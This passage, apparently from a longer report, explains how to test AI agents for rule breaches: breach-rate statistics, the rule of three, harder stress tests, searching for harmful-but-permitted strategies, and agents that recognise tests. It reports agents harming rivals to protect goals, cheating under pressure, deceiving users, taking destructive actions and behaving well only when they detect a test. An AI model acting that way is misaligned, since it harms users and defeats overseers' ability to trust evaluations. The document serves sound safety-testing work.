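A low breach rate can also mean that agents seldom reached the point where breaking a rule would have helped. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate into how often the agent reaches a decision, by either taking the harmful action or refusing it, and how often it then chooses harm. In their simulated office, a low rate of harm mostly reflected runs that never reached a decision, not refusals. Suppose an agent breaks a limit in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%. If it faced the choice in only 40 runs, it broke the limit half the times it had the choice, and a more capable agent that faced the choice more often could do far more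 damage.

### Making the test hard enough

A test under easy conditions is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it is about to lose. In the simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive once the games had a deadline. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the one model they studied was more willing to do harm when it judged the goal more important. In earlier research by Ozer and colleagues, however, the only kind of pressure that increased cheating was telling agents that they had repeatedly failed. Testers should therefore vary deadlines, rewards and earlier failures separately to see which causes breaches.

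Tests also need to last long enough, because an agent may keep to a limit for the first hour and abandon it after a rival has blocked it ten times. In the simulated societies, agents running Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 violations, and the number was still rising when the simulation ended.

The groups should include models from different developers, because copies of one model may settle too easily, as they did in the shared-backend experiment. Testing every combination is expensive. The 20 models in Gray Swan's test form 210 pairs, counting each model paired with a copy of itself, so testing each pair 3,000 times would take 630,000 runs. A tester can start with the models most likely to meet each other, then add those with the worst individual records.

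Shorter tests can help identify which models need longer ones. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models on harmful motives, the ability to act on them and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. The result correlated at 0.84 with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios, some of which involved undermining rival agents. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation and can't replace the longer tests.

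None of this reveals the worst that an agent could do within the rules, because ordinary agents may not look for it. A tester can search for it directly:

1. Give a capable agent the rules and a sealed copy of the server, and tell it to cost a rival as much work as possible by permitted means.
2. Check each action against the rules, and discard any run that contains a banned one.
3. Rank the remaining runs by how much work the rival lost.
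4. Repeat the search with other models and more computing time, and see whether the worst result keeps getting worse.
5. Close the most serious gap, check that honest agents can still do their work, and search again.

If a search for harmful strategies finds a worse one when given ten times as much computing time, the original search was not thorough enough. The tester can estimate how much the search misses by adding known gaps to the limits. If the search finds 15 of 20, it probably misses about a quarter of similar gaps, and perhaps a larger share of those nobody has thought of.

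### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent breaks a limit with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest breach rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large *n*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 3,000 runs without a breach, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no breaches.

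| Clean runs | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches in a million interactions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that. One breach in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Whether 1,000 breaches in a million interactions are acceptable depends on what each one does. For example, an operator can resume a paused process but cannot undo the leak of a secret.

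The calculation also assumes that every run adds new information. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same scenario, the test amounts to only 30 runs, and the agent might still break the limit in up to 9.5% of new scenarios. Testers therefore usually learn more by varying the scenarios than by repeating them.

A detector that misses breaches weakens the result too. If it catches only half of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 in 1,000 after 3,000 apparently clean runs.

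A breach rate that is low enough for a single agent may be too high for a group. If each of 100 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a limit during a task, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5%. The others may then copy the breach, as the agents in DeepMind's swarm did. To measure how often this happens, a tester has to count each group as one run, and needs 3,000 group runs without a breach to put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate.

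### Agents that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that agents behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. But some models can tell when they are in a test, as Fable 5.2 did when it treated its simulated vending business as an exam. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of test runs and obeys every rule in those. Only the other 300 of 3,000 runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the bound on its breach rate in such situations rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

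Jaipersaud and Creager found that adding a fictional setting to a choice moved their model towards refusing harm. An agent tested in a simulated office may therefore look safer than it is.

Testers can make simulations more convincing by using records of real work, including old files and unrelated messages. They can also run the same conflict while telling some agents that it is an exercise and others that the server is in use. If the two groups breach the limits at different rates, the results of ordinary tests are unreliable. If the rates are the same, the agents may have ignored what they were told and used other clues to judge whether the conflict was real.

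An operator can also place decoys in a live system, such as a dummy process that holds a lock and does no useful work. This tests agents under real conditions without risking anybody's data. The decoys have to look like ordinary processes, and agents should not learn how to tell them apart, because an agent that mistakes a real process for a decoy might think it harmless to destroy.

Whether an agent recognizes a test matters less for hard limits. If the server blocks an agent from deleting another user's files, the block works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test. The tester then mainly needs to check whether anyone can bypass the block, and can openly tell the agent to try.

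### Changes after deployment

A test covers a particular model with particular tools and rivals, all of which can change. Changing the harness alone can affect the result. *ClashBench* ran the same model on the same case in two harnesses, and in 17.9% of comparisons the model interfered in one but not the other. The average interference rates differed by only 1.5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. An operator who switched harnesses and checked only the average would have missed these changes.

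Operators should therefore repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the harness or the agents' access rights. They have less warning when somebody else's agent changes. A marketplace could require owners to report a new model before using it, but it would still need to watch for sudden changes in behaviour, because some owners won't comply.

Reports from real use can suggest new scenarios to test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their task and used some form of deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports that users posted publicly. An AI system classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and neither collection records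 how often agents worked without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a breach rate.

A gradual release can provide a larger sample than testing alone. Suppose an agent breaks a limit once in 10,000 interactions. A test of 3,000 runs has about a 74% chance of showing no breach. If the operator then lets the agent handle 30,000 real interactions, the operator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, provided that it detects every one. The operator can limit the damage by starting with work it can restore from backups, and giving the agent access to anything irreplaceable only after that stage has passed without a breach.
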